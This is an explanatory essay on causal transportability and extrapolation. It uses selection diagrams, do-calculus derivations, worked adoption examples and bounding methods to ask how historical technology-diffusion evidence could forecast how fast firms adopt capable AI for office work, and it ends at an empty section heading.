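# Transportability and causal-mechanism models for carrying historical evidence to novel cases

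## Carrying a past finding to a new case

Transportability theory, a part of causal inference, sets out when researchers who have measured a causal effect in one population can calculate the effect in another, and which data they need from each. Philosophers of science call the same problem extrapolation, and mostly approach it by comparing mechanisms, the steps through which a cause produces its effect. Many standard cases come from medicine, where a doctor may have to treat a child using evidence from a trial in adults. Forecasters face the problem whenever they argue from precedent.

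Once AI systems can do most office tasks, how long will it take for most firms to use them for that work? The wording of this forecasting question, the "office question", matters because surveys already give very different figures for AI use. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service as of September 2026. The US Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the previous two weeks. In the October 2026 figures charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026), the share is 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) points out that the Census share jumped from about 10% to about 18% in late 2025, when the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function rather than only in producing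 goods and services. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms in four countries use AI, but the executives who answered averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it. None of these figures shows how many firms use AI for most of their office work.

The quickest way to get a number for a new case is to average past cases. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) estimated how long 31 technologies took to get from invention to adoption in up to 139 countries, and found a mean lag of 41 years. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) had earlier estimated 47 years for 15 technologies.

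Anyone who answers "about 41 years" has assumed that AI comes from the same population as steamships, electricity and mobile phones, and that nothing is known to set it apart. But the mean lag is 119 years for ships, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G networks, and the standard deviation across all the estimates is 35 years. In the data of Fink and colleagues, differences between technologies account for about 58% of the variation in lags, roughly twice as much as differences between countries. The lag for AI therefore probably depends mostly on what sort of technology it is, which the average doesn't take into account. A forecaster could use only the digital technologies and get a much shorter lag, but that choice would have to rest on a belief about what makes technologies spread.

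Fitting a trend doesn't remove the difficulty. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster for every ten years later it was invented, and noted that this cannot go on forever. The internet was invented in 1983, by Fink and colleagues' dating, and had a lag of 6 years. Extending the trend from there gives a technology invented in 2023 a lag of about minus 11 years.

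Even a perfect average of the historical lags would also measure a different interval from the one in the office question. The historical lags run from a technology's invention, which for the electric car means a General Motors prototype of 1973, to its arrival in a country. The office question is about the time between AI reaching a certain level of ability and most firms using it for a certain kind of work.

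The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this kind of reasoning simple induction, which carries a causal finding over unless there is a specific reason not to. Trott notes an odd consequence in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. The less a researcher knows about either population, the easier the inference is to justify, because the researcher can name fewer differences between them.

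In a causal approach, the forecaster identifies what caused the past lags and checks whether those causes still operate. Fink and colleagues mention several possible causes. The motor car needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops as well as factories. Users had to learn new skills, and businesses often had to reorganise or find new business models before they benefited from a technology. An AI service that reaches a firm over its existing internet connection needs no equivalent of the roads and petrol stations. It is much less clear whether the firm can also avoid reorganising, and a forecast of 41 years, or of 6, doesn't help answer that question.

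### The basic vocabulary

Cartwright's *A Case Study in Realism* quotes a 1944 example from Trygve Haavelmo, one of the founders of econometrics. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can establish an accurate rule linking the position of the accelerator pedal to the car's top speed. The rule is good enough for driving that car on that road, but it doesn't explain how the car works and may fail as soon as any working part changes.

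The test runs are the **source**, the set of cases in which someone made the finding. A drive up a mountain is the **target**, the case to which the driver wants to apply it. **External validity** is the extent to which the finding holds outside the test setting, while internal validity concerns whether it is correct for the flat road used in the tests. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) separates two problems: generalising from a sample to the population it came from, and transporting a finding to a distinct population. Averaging past lags treats the office question as generalising from a sample, and most of the trouble comes from the possibility that it instead requires transporting the finding to a distinct population.

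A **mechanism**, in the usage of Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, is the process that determines the value of one variable from the values of its direct causes. Pressing the pedal increases the flow of fuel, and the flow of fuel together with the slope of the road determines the speed. A **causal diagram** draws this with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects:

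pedal → fuel → speed ← slope

A missing arrow also represents a causal claim. For example, the absence of an arrow from the car's colour to its speed represents the claim that repainting the car would not change its speed.

Now suppose an analyst has no test results, only a log of ordinary journeys. Drivers press harder when they go uphill, so the diagram gains an arrow from slope to pedal. Slope now affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, which is called **confounding**. As an invented example, suppose half of the driving is flat and half uphill. A light press gives 60 km/h on the flat and 40 uphill, while a hard press gives 80 on the flat and 60 uphill. The driver presses hard 90% of the time uphill and 10% of the time on the flat. In the log, speed averages 62 km/h with hard presses and 58 with light ones, so the pedal seems to have almost no effect, even though a hard press adds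 20 km/h on any given stretch of road.

The log records **observation**. What the driver wants to know is the result of an **intervention**: setting the pedal to a position regardless of the slope. Pearl and Bareinboim write this as do(x), meaning that someone sets the variable X to the value x, which deletes all arrows into X and leaves the rest of the diagram alone. With Y for speed and Z for slope, the difference comes down to one factor, as Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, show for the general case in which adjusting for Z removes the confounding:

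P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The first line weights each slope by how often it occurs with that pedal position, and the second by how often it occurs overall.

Technologies that needed little new equipment have often spread fast, but many of them are also recent, and reached countries that were richer and better connected than those the steamship reached. The raw historical record can't show how much of the speed came from needing little equipment and how much came from arriving later.

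The last term is **invariance**, which means that a mechanism stays the same when the setting or other parts of the system change. The do(x) operation already relies on it, since the engine has to respond to fuel in the same way whoever or whatever moves the pedal. Carrying a finding to a new population also requires the mechanism to be the same in the source and the target. The rule linking pedal and speed does not meet this requirement, because it holds only for a given road and state of the car. The engine's response to fuel comes closer. Haavelmo called this property autonomy, and the 41-year lag has very little of it, because the lag depends jointly on prices, skills, infrastructure and management, and a change in any of them could change the lag.

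### How source and target can differ

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three levels at which populations differ. His example concerns schools. Suppose that cutting class sizes raises pupils' performance, and raises it more where teachers are better. In a simplified version of his equation,

Y = c + βX + γWX + v

where Y is performance, X the cut in class size, W teacher quality and v everything else that matters. One unit of X then raises Y by β + γW.

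The first level is the distribution of conditions. If β is 1, γ is 0.5, and teacher quality averages 8 in the source and 4 in the target (again, the numbers are only for illustration), the effect is 5 points in the source and 3 in the target. Schools work the same way in both places and only the supply of good teachers differs, so a researcher can correct for the difference by reweighting the source result with data on teachers in the target.

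The second level is the strength of effects, here the parameters β and γ. If γ in the target is −0.5, the true effect there is a loss of 1 point, but the reweighted forecast is still a gain of 3. In Khosrowi's example of how such a reversal could happen, supplementary teaching may strengthen the effect of schooling in one population because it helps pupils review classwork, and weaken it in another where classmates stigmatise those who need extra help.

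At the third level, the mechanism itself has a different structure, with an arrow missing or reversed. Smaller classes might help in the source because teachers give each pupil more attention, but do nothing in a target where teachers lecture the same way to ten pupils as to forty. The intervention can also create the difference, so that a model that was accurate beforehand is wrong afterwards. Trott retells a case that Steel takes from the anthropologist James Scott, in which an irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. At first nearly everyone gained. But the quick turnaround between crops made it worthwhile for landowners to rent combine harvesters, and once they no longer needed field labour, the wages, feasts and lenient tenancies that had tied them to poorer villagers fell away.

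Reweighting handles only the first level, and it works only if the other two match. Khosrowi argues that researchers often assume this match without evidence, and that checking it can require knowing so much about the target that the source is no longer needed. This problem is known as the extrapolator's circle.

All of this applies to the office question. Conditions differ because firms now keep digital records, whereas firms in 1980 kept paper ones. The effect of a price fall on firms' decisions may be stronger or weaker when the product does a whole job than when it speeds up part of one. And if a system can take over a task without staff learning to operate it, the causal chain no longer includes a step that slowed earlier technologies.

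AI may also be new in two ways that comparing familiar variables doesn't capture. First, it may involve a cause at a level nobody has seen before. If experiments have cut classes from 25 pupils to 15, the equation above still gives a figure for one pupil per teacher, but no data support extending the straight line that far. Statisticians require positivity, which *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) describes as sufficient overlap between source and target in the relevant characteristics. The office question supposes a technology that can do most of the work, but earlier office machines took over typing, filing or arithmetic, so there is no past case at that level.

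The other is a variable that the past cases lack. An AI system might help with its own adoption, for instance by rewriting a firm's old software or training its staff, which tractors and telephones did not do. Reweighting past cases cannot recover the effect of a factor that was zero in all of them. Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, distinguishes transportability from forecasting the effects of interventions that have never been tried, and holds that such forecasts require structural models with new ingredients. Pearl and Bareinboim's basic definition of transportability also assumes that the source and target share one causal diagram.

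### Where the two traditions come from

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley framed the problem in 1963, when they asked to which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an experimental effect generalises. The literature that followed mostly lists "threats" to validity, or explanations of what can go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that it rarely states "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which a transfer would be correct. They suggest a social reason for this, which is that listing threats makes a researcher look prudent while stating an assumption invites attack. The complaint seems fair, and it applies well to technology forecasting, where people who use an average of past lags rarely write down the very strong assumption behind it.

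Researchers needed a formal language to state such assumptions exactly. Sewall Wright had drawn causal diagrams in 1921 and Haavelmo had modelled interventions in 1943, but the general theory of causal graphs dates from the late 1980s and the 1990s. It includes Pearl's do-calculus of 1995, three rules for turning statements about interventions into statements about data. In 2011 Pearl and Bareinboim extended the approach to pairs of populations, with diagrams that mark which mechanisms may differ between them. One application they later described is using the results of an experiment from several years ago when the population has since changed. Historical evidence about technology also comes from populations that have since changed, though seldom from experiments.

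The philosophical tradition grew out of a dispute over animal research. Aflatoxins, poisons from mould, caused cancer in rats but not in mice. Testing them on people would be unethical, so toxicologists needed some basis for deciding which animal humans resemble. In 1996, Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks argued for scepticism about inferring effects in humans from effects in animals. Steel replied in 2008 with a method for comparing mechanisms at selected stages.

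Neither tradition dominates practice in medicine, which perhaps needs them most. Wang and colleagues reviewed statistical methods for extrapolating between patient populations and found 218 in 159 papers. They classed 184 as Bayesian, 25 as frequentist and only 9 as causal inference, although some in the first two groups borrow causal techniques. The review excluded papers without outcomes from the target population. Most of the Bayesian methods use those outcomes to set how much weight the source data get, but the office question has no target outcomes yet.

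## Selection diagrams and transport formulas

Transportability theory can yield the effect of an intervention that nobody has tried in the target. It relies on assumptions about which mechanisms the source and target share, stated precisely enough for an algorithm to determine which findings carry over.

### Formal definitions

The assumptions concern a **structural causal model**. As Pearl and Bareinboim define it, such a model consists of background variables that it leaves unexplained, variables that it does explain, a function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. A model of firms buying a machine might have three functions:

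size = f₁(u₁)

purchase = f₂(size, u₂)

output = f₃(purchase, u₃)

The u terms are background variables, such as the founder's wealth or local demand, and each function is one mechanism. Size does not appear in the third function. Like a missing arrow, this absence is a causal claim, that a firm's size affects its output only through the purchase. An intervention on the purchase replaces the second function with a constant.

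A causal diagram shows which variables enter each function, but not the functions themselves. Many models therefore fit the same diagram, and a result derived from the diagram holds for all of them, whether or not the effects are linear. A dashed two-headed arrow between two variables means that some hidden factor may affect both.

The source and target populations have separate models, which share a diagram but may have different functions. The **selection diagram** is the shared diagram plus an arrow S → V into every variable V whose function or background variables might differ between the two populations. An asterisk marks quantities in the target. S = s* selects the target population, so P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*), and the analyst can then treat S like any other variable in the diagram.

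A marker means only that a mechanism might differ between the two populations, so analysts need to justify the markers they leave out. By omitting one, an analyst claims that the function and the distribution of background factors are both the same in the two populations. On the office question, an analyst who left the marker off "the firm reorganises its work" would be claiming that managers respond to a capable AI system as they once responded to electric motors, with the same mix of bold and cautious managers. Marking every variable avoids all such claims, but then the source evidence is useless and the effect has to be estimated from the target's own data. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that drawing a selection diagram takes more knowledge than drawing a diagram for one population. Their method assumes the analyst already has that knowledge.

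An effect is **transportable** if observations and experiments in the source, together with observations in the target, uniquely determine its value in every pair of models that fits the selection diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect trivially transportable when the target's observations are enough by themselves, and directly transportable when the effect is the same in both populations. For example, an effect is directly transportable when the only marker in the diagram is on the treatment X. People in the two places may differ in how readily they take a treatment, but a trial that assigns it at random removes that difference.

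The historical record of technology contains few experiments, so an analyst using it must first infer the effect in the source from observations. Any mistake in that inference carries over to the estimate for the target.

### Los Angeles and New York

Pearl and Bareinboim explain the theory with an example in which researchers have run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the same treatment in New York, where they can observe people but can't experiment on them.

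Suppose New Yorkers are older on average, and the only marker in the diagram points to age, Z. The effect at any given age is then the same in both cities, and the transport formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first factor comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second from New York's population statistics. Demographers have reweighted figures this way for about a century, and the diagram shows when it is correct to do so.

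In an invented example, a trial in the source country finds that a subsidy for business software raises adoption by 10 percentage points among small firms and by 30 among large ones. Half of the firms there are small, so the average effect is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 points. In the target country, 80% of firms are small, and the average effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 points.

This is right only if firms of the same size respond the same way in both countries. A hidden cause of both size and adoption would break that condition. Suppose that easy bank credit makes firms larger and more likely to adopt software, and that target firms are small mainly because a law penalises growth. Many small firms in the target then have good credit, unlike small firms in the source, and the 10-point figure no longer applies to them.

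Pearl and Bareinboim's next case replaces age with language skill. Age still shapes how people respond to the treatment, but nobody has measured it, and language skill matters only as a sign of age. The researchers find that skill levels differ between the cities. If the cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers merely learn the language younger, the marker belongs on skill, and the right formula involves no reweighting at all:

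P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

Reweighting by skill would introduce an error because a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skill probably differ in age. If the difference in skill between the cities instead reflects a difference in age, the Los Angeles average doesn't apply to New York without adjustment.

The same thing can happen with the subsidy. Suppose the trial recorded whether each firm was on a small-business tax register, but not its size. The effect is again 10 points for registered firms and 30 for the rest, and half of the source firms and 80% of the target firms are on the register. If registration follows size exactly and the target has more small firms, the effect there is 14 points. If both countries have the same mix of sizes and more target firms are registered only because the tax office simplified the form, the effect is 20 points. The trial results and registration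 rates are identical in both cases, so choosing between the formulas requires knowing how firms come to be on the register.

Pearl and Bareinboim make the general point that any distribution of treatment, proxy and outcome that the language-skill process can produce could also have come from the age process. We therefore can't tell the two processes apart by collecting more data of the same kind from one population. Comparing the two populations can help a little. For instance, if only the registration rules differ, firms without a subsidy should adopt the software at the same overall rate in both countries.

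### A variable between cause and outcome

In the last of the three cases Z is a consequence of the treatment, such as a biomarker that lies between a drug and a disease. Pearl and Bareinboim describe this case as one place at two different times, which brings it close to the use of historical evidence. A long trial finds that a treatment's effect on cholesterol is a good guide to its effect on heart disease. Manufacturers respond by selling products that lower cholesterol, and the population that the trial described no longer exists. If the change lies in how people's biomarker responds to the drug, the marker points to Z and the formula becomes

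P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

For example, let X be software adoption, Z staff retraining, and Y success, meaning higher output within a year. In the source trial, adopters succeed with probability 0.6 if they retrain their staff and 0.2 if they don't. Since 70% of them retrain, the overall probability of success is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. In the target, where courses are scarce, only 30% of adopters retrain, so the probability is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32.

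The weight has to be the retraining rate among adopters. Suppose a fifth of target firms have adopted the software and no other firm retrains. Then 6% of all firms have retrained, and an analyst who used that overall rate as the weight, as in the age formula, would get 0.224.

The transport formula still holds even if adoption and success share hidden causes in the target, because the source trial assigned adoption at random, but two other kinds of confounding matter.

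The transport formula can give the wrong answer if adoption and retraining have a hidden common cause in the target. In a hypothetical target, half of the firms are well run, and good management helps a firm succeed only by making retraining more likely. Well-run firms retrain 50% of the time when they adopt and the others 10%, so 30% would retrain if every firm adopted. But if well-run firms make up 90% of actual adopters, the retraining rate among adopters in the records is 46%, and the formula gives a success rate under adoption of 0.384 when the true rate is 0.32. A trial in the target that measured only retraining would correct this, though it would cost more than observing.

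The other is a hidden common cause of retraining and success. The trial randomized adoption but let firms decide whether to retrain. Perhaps retraining has no effect, and the 70% of source firms that retrained were those with able managers, who would have succeeded 60% of the time anyway. If the target has just as many able managers but fewer courses, success there stays at 0.48 and the forecast of 0.32 is wrong. The target's records would reveal the mistake if its adopters were representative of its firms, but they may not if hidden factors also affect who adopts. Bareinboim and Pearl give a diagram with a hidden common cause of Z and Y as a case where transport fails no matter how many samples researchers collect.

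The historical claim that firms benefited from a technology only after they reorganised is open to the same doubt wherever nobody assigned firms to reorganise. The strictness of these conditions may also explain why Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, knew of no published study that argued convincingly that an effect could be transported only by adjusting for variables the treatment itself had changed.

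### Deriving a formula with the do-calculus

Intuition is unreliable for finding the right formula in larger diagrams, so analysts derive it with Pearl's do-calculus. Its three rules allow changes to an expression when certain variables are separated in the diagram.

Separation depends on paths, which are sequences of connected arrows pointing in any direction. Holding fixed a common cause, or a variable in the middle of a causal chain, blocks the path through it. A common effect blocks a path until someone conditions on it. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but a person who learns that at least one coin landed tails, and then sees a head, knows that the other coin landed tails. In the software example, retraining was a common effect of able managers and the supply of courses. Comparing source and target firms with the same retraining status therefore meant comparing firms whose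 managers differed in ability.

In words, and with X already set by intervention, the rules are:

- **Observations.** An analyst may add or drop an observation of Z if it carries no further information about Y, given everything else in the expression.
- **Exchange.** An analyst may replace setting Z with observing Z if the two variables would be unrelated once Z's own effects were cut off. Any association between them then comes from what Z causes.
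- **Actions.** An analyst may add or drop an intervention on Z if Z has no causal route to Y that the other variables in the expression leave open. Further conditions apply when the expression also includes observed consequences of Z.

Pearl and Bareinboim's Theorem 1 uses the rules of do-calculus to test transportability. The analyst starts from P(y | do(x), s*) and applies the rules until S appears only in terms without a do. Every remaining term can then be estimated from available data. A term with a do but no S is the same in both populations, so it can be estimated from the source experiment, and a term with S but no do can be estimated from observational data in the target. A term with both would require an experiment in the target.

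For the age case the derivation, which Bareinboim and Pearl set out line by line in their 2016 paper, is short:

P(y | do(x), s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | s*)

The first step splits the population by age. The second uses the rule on observations, because once age is fixed, knowing the city gives no further information about the outcome. The last uses the rule on actions, since treatment can't change anyone's age, and P(z | s*) is P*(z). This last step fails if retraining replaces age, because adoption affects retraining. The exchange rule can then turn P(z | do(x), s*) into P*(z | x), but only if adoption and retraining have no hidden common cause, which is why the retraining example assumes they have none.

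A derivation also shows which data are worth collecting. For one larger diagram with two markers, Pearl and Bareinboim obtain a formula that leaves out two of the variables, so researchers needn't measure them in either population.

Theorem 1 gives no method for finding the right sequence of steps or for telling whether one exists. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) solves this with an algorithm that either returns a correct formula or identifies a structure in the diagram that makes transport impossible. The paper also proves that the do-calculus is **complete** for this task, which means that if no sequence of its three rules produces a formula, no formula exists, and a larger sample would not help.

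Completeness is relative to the diagram, and the algorithm will return a formula even if the diagram is wrong. The completeness result also applies only when the analyst assumes nothing about the shape of the functions. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a worst-case analysis, because any variable may then alter the effect of any other. An analyst who assumes, for example, that effects are additive can sometimes transport a result that the algorithm rejects. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* points out that a finding of "not transportable" rules out an exact value but not a range.

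### An effect that cannot be transported

The smallest diagram in which the effect of X on Y cannot be transported has only those two observed variables. X affects Y, a hidden factor affects both, and Y has a selection marker. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that transport is impossible here by constructing two models that match on all the available data but give different effects in the target.

The models are purely logical, but a story can illustrate them. Half of all managers want a new system, and managers who are left alone do as they wish. In the source, disruption follows whenever a firm's decision goes against its manager's wishes. Under model A, disruption in the target follows whenever the decision matches the manager's wishes. Under model B, every firm in the target suffers disruption whatever it decides.

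| Firms with disruption | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Source, ordinary records | 0% | 0% |
| Source, experiment | 50% | 50% |
| Target, ordinary records | 100% | 100% |
| Target, if every firm had to adopt | 50% | 100% |

The first three rows contain everything a researcher could ever observe, and they are the same for both models. The fourth row contains the quantity of interest.

The target's records would give the answer directly if no hidden factor affected both adoption and disruption, and the source experiment would carry over unchanged if there were no marker on the outcome. Someone who believes that AI changes what firms get out of adopting, and that early adopters differ from other firms in ways nobody has recorded, needs this diagram or a more complicated version of it. More historical evidence won't resolve the problem unless that person also assumes something about the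 size or shape of the effects.

### Several sources

Evidence about technology comes from many past cases, and the theory extends to several sources at once. Bareinboim and Pearl, in *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments*, give an example in which diet affects cholesterol, cholesterol affects a biomarker, and the biomarker affects heart failure. Researchers want the effect of cholesterol on heart failure in a target population. In population *a* they have experimented on the biomarker and in population *b* on diet. Neither population is enough alone, even if researchers could run both experiments in it, but with the biomarker as Z the two together give

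P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P⁽ᵇ⁾(z | x, do(diet)) P⁽ᵃ⁾(y | do(z))

Population *b* supplies the link from cholesterol to the biomarker, and population *a* supplies the link from the biomarker to heart failure. But more sources are not always better than more experiments in one source. Bareinboim and Pearl also show a pair of diagrams for which both experiments in a single population are enough, while one experiment in each of two populations is not.

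On Pearl's approach, an analyst takes from each study only the relationships it shares with the target, instead of averaging the studies' results. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) complained that standard meta-analysis amounts to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas", and this criticism seems to apply to the mean lag of 41 years across ships, electricity and mobile networks. For the office question, an analyst could learn from one past technology how firms respond to falling prices and from another how quickly they retrain staff, provided that each relationship is the same for AI.

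Lee, Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *General Transportability*, developed a complete algorithm for combining observations and experiments from different populations. The algorithm also handles effects within subgroups. If it finds no formula, none exists without further assumptions about the form of the functions. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) relaxes the assumption that units don't affect one another. This matters for technology because firms copy one another and one firm's adoption can change another's. The paper extends selection diagrams to units linked in a network, with one marker for differences in the units' characteristics and another for differences in the network's structure.

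### Weighting in practice

Applied researchers often weight each person or firm in the source study so that the weighted sample resembles the target, instead of calculating the sum over z. Huitfeldt and colleagues describe two versions. If the target is the whole population from which the study drew its participants, the weight is one divided by the probability of being in the study. If the target is only those outside the study, the weight is the odds of being outside it.

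In the subsidy example, the second version gives the same result as the transport formula. If we pool 100 source firms, 50 of them small, with 100 target firms, 80 of them small, the odds that a small firm is in the target are 80 to 50, so each small source firm gets a weight of 1.6. The odds for a large firm are 20 to 50, so each large source firm gets a weight of 0.4. The 50 small source firms then count as 80 and the 50 large ones as 20, and the weighted average effect is again 14 points.

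Both the weights and the selection diagram require that, among people with the same measured characteristics, outcomes with the treatment have the same distribution in both populations, and that outcomes without it do too. Huitfeldt and colleagues think this assumption will often be implausible. To meet it, the analyst has to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations, including causes that have nothing to do with how well the treatment works. Their example is a trial that finds homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. If unmeasured causes of heart disease differ in the target population, an analyst using this approach probably can't predict anything there, although most people would readily conclude that homeopathy won't work there either.

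A weaker alternative is to assume only that the effect is the same size among similar people. This is enough for the subsidy calculation, which carries over differences of 10 and 30 points, not the adoption rates themselves. But whether two effects are the same size depends on the scale. Suppose 10% of small firms in the source adopt the software without the subsidy and 20% with it, while only 4% of small firms in the target adopt it without the subsidy. If the difference carries over, the subsidy will raise adoption among the target's small firms to 14%, but if the ratio carries over, only to 8%. A selection diagram allows neither forecast until someone has measured whatever makes those firms slower to adopt. Huitfeldt and colleagues leave experts to judge which assumption is closest to the truth in each case.

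## Targets with no data, unseen values or new variables

The formal theory is hard to apply to a future technology for three reasons. Nobody can yet measure the target terms in a transport formula, such as P*(z | x). The cause may take a value that no past case had, so there is no source result to reweight. And the target may contain a variable or an arrow that the source lacked, although the standard definitions use the same diagram for both populations. Analysts have remedies for each problem, but all of them substitute assumptions for the missing data.

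### Bounds in place of a single figure

In the retraining example, firms that adopt the software succeed with probability 0.6 if they retrain their staff and 0.2 if they don't. If a share r of adopters in the target would retrain, the probability of success there is 0.2 + 0.4r. For a product that isn't on sale yet, r is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the probability of success is between 0.2 and 0.6.

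An effect like this is **partially transportable**. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) defines this to mean that the available data and the selection diagram determine a range, narrower than 0 to 1, that contains the effect in every model consistent with them. Narrowing the range further requires more assumptions.

| Assumed share of adopters that retrain | Assumed success probabilities in the target | Success if firms adopt |
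|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | Same as in the source | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| 20% to 50% | Same as in the source | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| 20% to 50% | Each up to 0.1 higher or lower | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| 20% to 50% | Each up to 0.1 higher, never lower | 0.28 to 0.50 |

Every row relies on the same trial and uses no observations from the target. The range's width shrinks from 0.40 to 0.12 only because the analyst believes that between 20% and 50% of adopters will retrain. That belief may be sensible, for instance if course providers couldn't teach more than half of the staff in time. But if 80% retrain, perhaps because the software includes the training, success is 0.52, which is outside the narrower range.

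*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a general method for finding bounds when the algebra is harder. If adoption and success are both yes-or-no variables, there are only four types of firm. Some succeed either way, some fail either way, some succeed only if they adopt, and some succeed only if they don't. However complicated the hidden factors are, a model only has to specify the share of firms of each type, counted separately for firms that adopt of their own accord and firms that don't. A computer searches all possible shares and keeps those that reproduce the source data and give source and target the same unmarked mechanisms. The highest and lowest values of the target quantity among the remaining models are the upper and lower bounds. Since some remaining model reaches each bound, only more data or assumptions can narrow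 the range.

This gives a range even for the diagram in which transport is impossible. In that example, half of the target firms had adopted by choice, and every firm had suffered disruption. Forcing all firms to adopt changes nothing for the half that adopted anyway, so between 50% and 100% would suffer disruption. Models A and B give the two endpoints. But the range depends on the target's records. For a technology that nobody has adopted yet, with a marker on the outcome, it is 0% to 100%.

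Jalaldoust and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers, using it to bound the error rate in an unseen setting. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was five or higher. In the two source datasets the digit's colour agreed with the right answer 90% and 80% of the time, while in the target the link between colour and answer could be anything. An ordinarily trained classifier could be wrong about 95% of the time in the worst target, far worse than guessing. A classifier trained against the worst cases that the search found was wrong at most about 25% of the time, the same as one given only grey images. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because their method used the selection diagram and the ordinary ones didn't. Most of the gain probably came from the diagram's information about which relationship might change.

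Sometimes a forecaster has a few facts about the target, such as published averages. Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026), in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, study what researchers can do with individual records from the source and only summary figures from the target. One method, entropy balancing, weights the source cases to reproduce the target's averages while keeping the weights as equal as possible. It works if either the outcome or the logarithm of the target-to-source density ratio depends linearly on the averaged characteristics. Otherwise, matching the averages may not be enough. For example, two countries can both have an average firm size of 50, one because every firm has 50 employees and the other because half have 5 and half have 95. If software pays off only above 80 employees, it pays off for no firms in the first country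 and half the firms in the second.

For the office question, a forecaster could project the size and industry mix of firms a few years ahead with some confidence, because these change slowly. The share of firms that will retrain or reorganise for AI is much harder to project, and it probably matters more.

### Limits on how far a mechanism can move

A selection marker shows that a mechanism may differ between populations, but not by how much, so a selection diagram cannot express the assumption that each success probability moves by at most 0.1. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, which Felekis and colleagues published in August 2026, builds such limits into the theory. It covers targets that have data but for which the do-calculus yields no formula, and targets with no data, for which a formula would be useless even if it existed.

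The analyst starts from a complete source model, names the mechanisms that may shift, and sets a maximum for each shift and for the change in background conditions. The analyst then uses optimisation to look for a single adjustment, applied under all the interventions of interest, that brings the source's results as close as possible to the worst target within those limits. The remaining error gives a **certified interval**, which contains the true value for every target within the limits.

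For an average outcome in a linear model, the interval extends on each side by the sum of three terms: the error introduced by the adjustment, the largest possible effect of the mechanism shifts, and the largest possible effect of the changed background. Suppose each hour of training raises a worker's output by 2 units in the source. The analyst allows this coefficient to differ by up to 0.5 in the target, and output without training to differ by up to 1. If the analyst makes no adjustment, the forecast for workers with three hours of training is 6 units above the source's untrained average, give or take 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5. For workers with no training, the coefficient doesn't matter and the margin is 1.

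Analysts can also declare a direction, for example that the coefficient will rise by between 0.3 and 0.7. Felekis and colleagues tried this on the two-variable diagram in which exact transport is impossible. They declared a rise of 0.5, which was the true shift, with a margin of 0.2 either way. The resulting intervals contained the true average outcome at both settings of the cause. When they kept the margin but declared no direction, one interval stopped at 1.72 and missed the true value of 1.80. The interval that contained this value when they declared the direction was 3.2 wide, so it didn't rule out much.

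Two further tests used no target data. The researchers drew 100 targets at random from sets of possible shifts and checked how many fell inside the intervals. In a three-variable model, when both the declared limit on shifts and the size of the targets' shifts were 0.5, the intervals contained every target. When the researchers declared a limit of only 0.2 for the same targets, the tighter of their two kinds of interval contained 61% of targets for one intervention and 89% for the other. In a six-variable model of lung cancer, setting the limit too low reduced coverage to 30%. Raising the limit to 1.0 made that model's intervals more than ten times as wide as the typical value of the quantity being estimated. The mathematics guarantees full coverage when shifts stay within the limit, so the more informative result is how quickly the intervals become too wide to use as the limit rises.

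The ecological test examined whether the effect of tree canopy on dissolved oxygen in Portland's urban streams carries over to one of them, Fanno Creek, where environmental conditions differ. It used 247 observations from the other streams and 100 from the creek. The researchers did not change the canopy experimentally, so the "true" effect comes from a fitted linear model. The tighter interval contained this effect at all four canopy levels once the limit on background change reached 2, the first setting tried that exceeded the actual difference of about 1.2. The researchers also tried choosing the limit that best fitted the creek's ordinary records, but this gave 0.2, at which the tighter interval missed the effect every time.

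The method also requires a linear model, a known diagram that source and target share, and an accurate source model. The interval does not include the source model's estimation error. Historical evidence on technology hardly ever meets these requirements. Stating a maximum shift is still useful without the rest of the method, but the Fanno Creek case shows the risk of choosing that maximum by how well it fits what is already observable.

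### Values with no precedent

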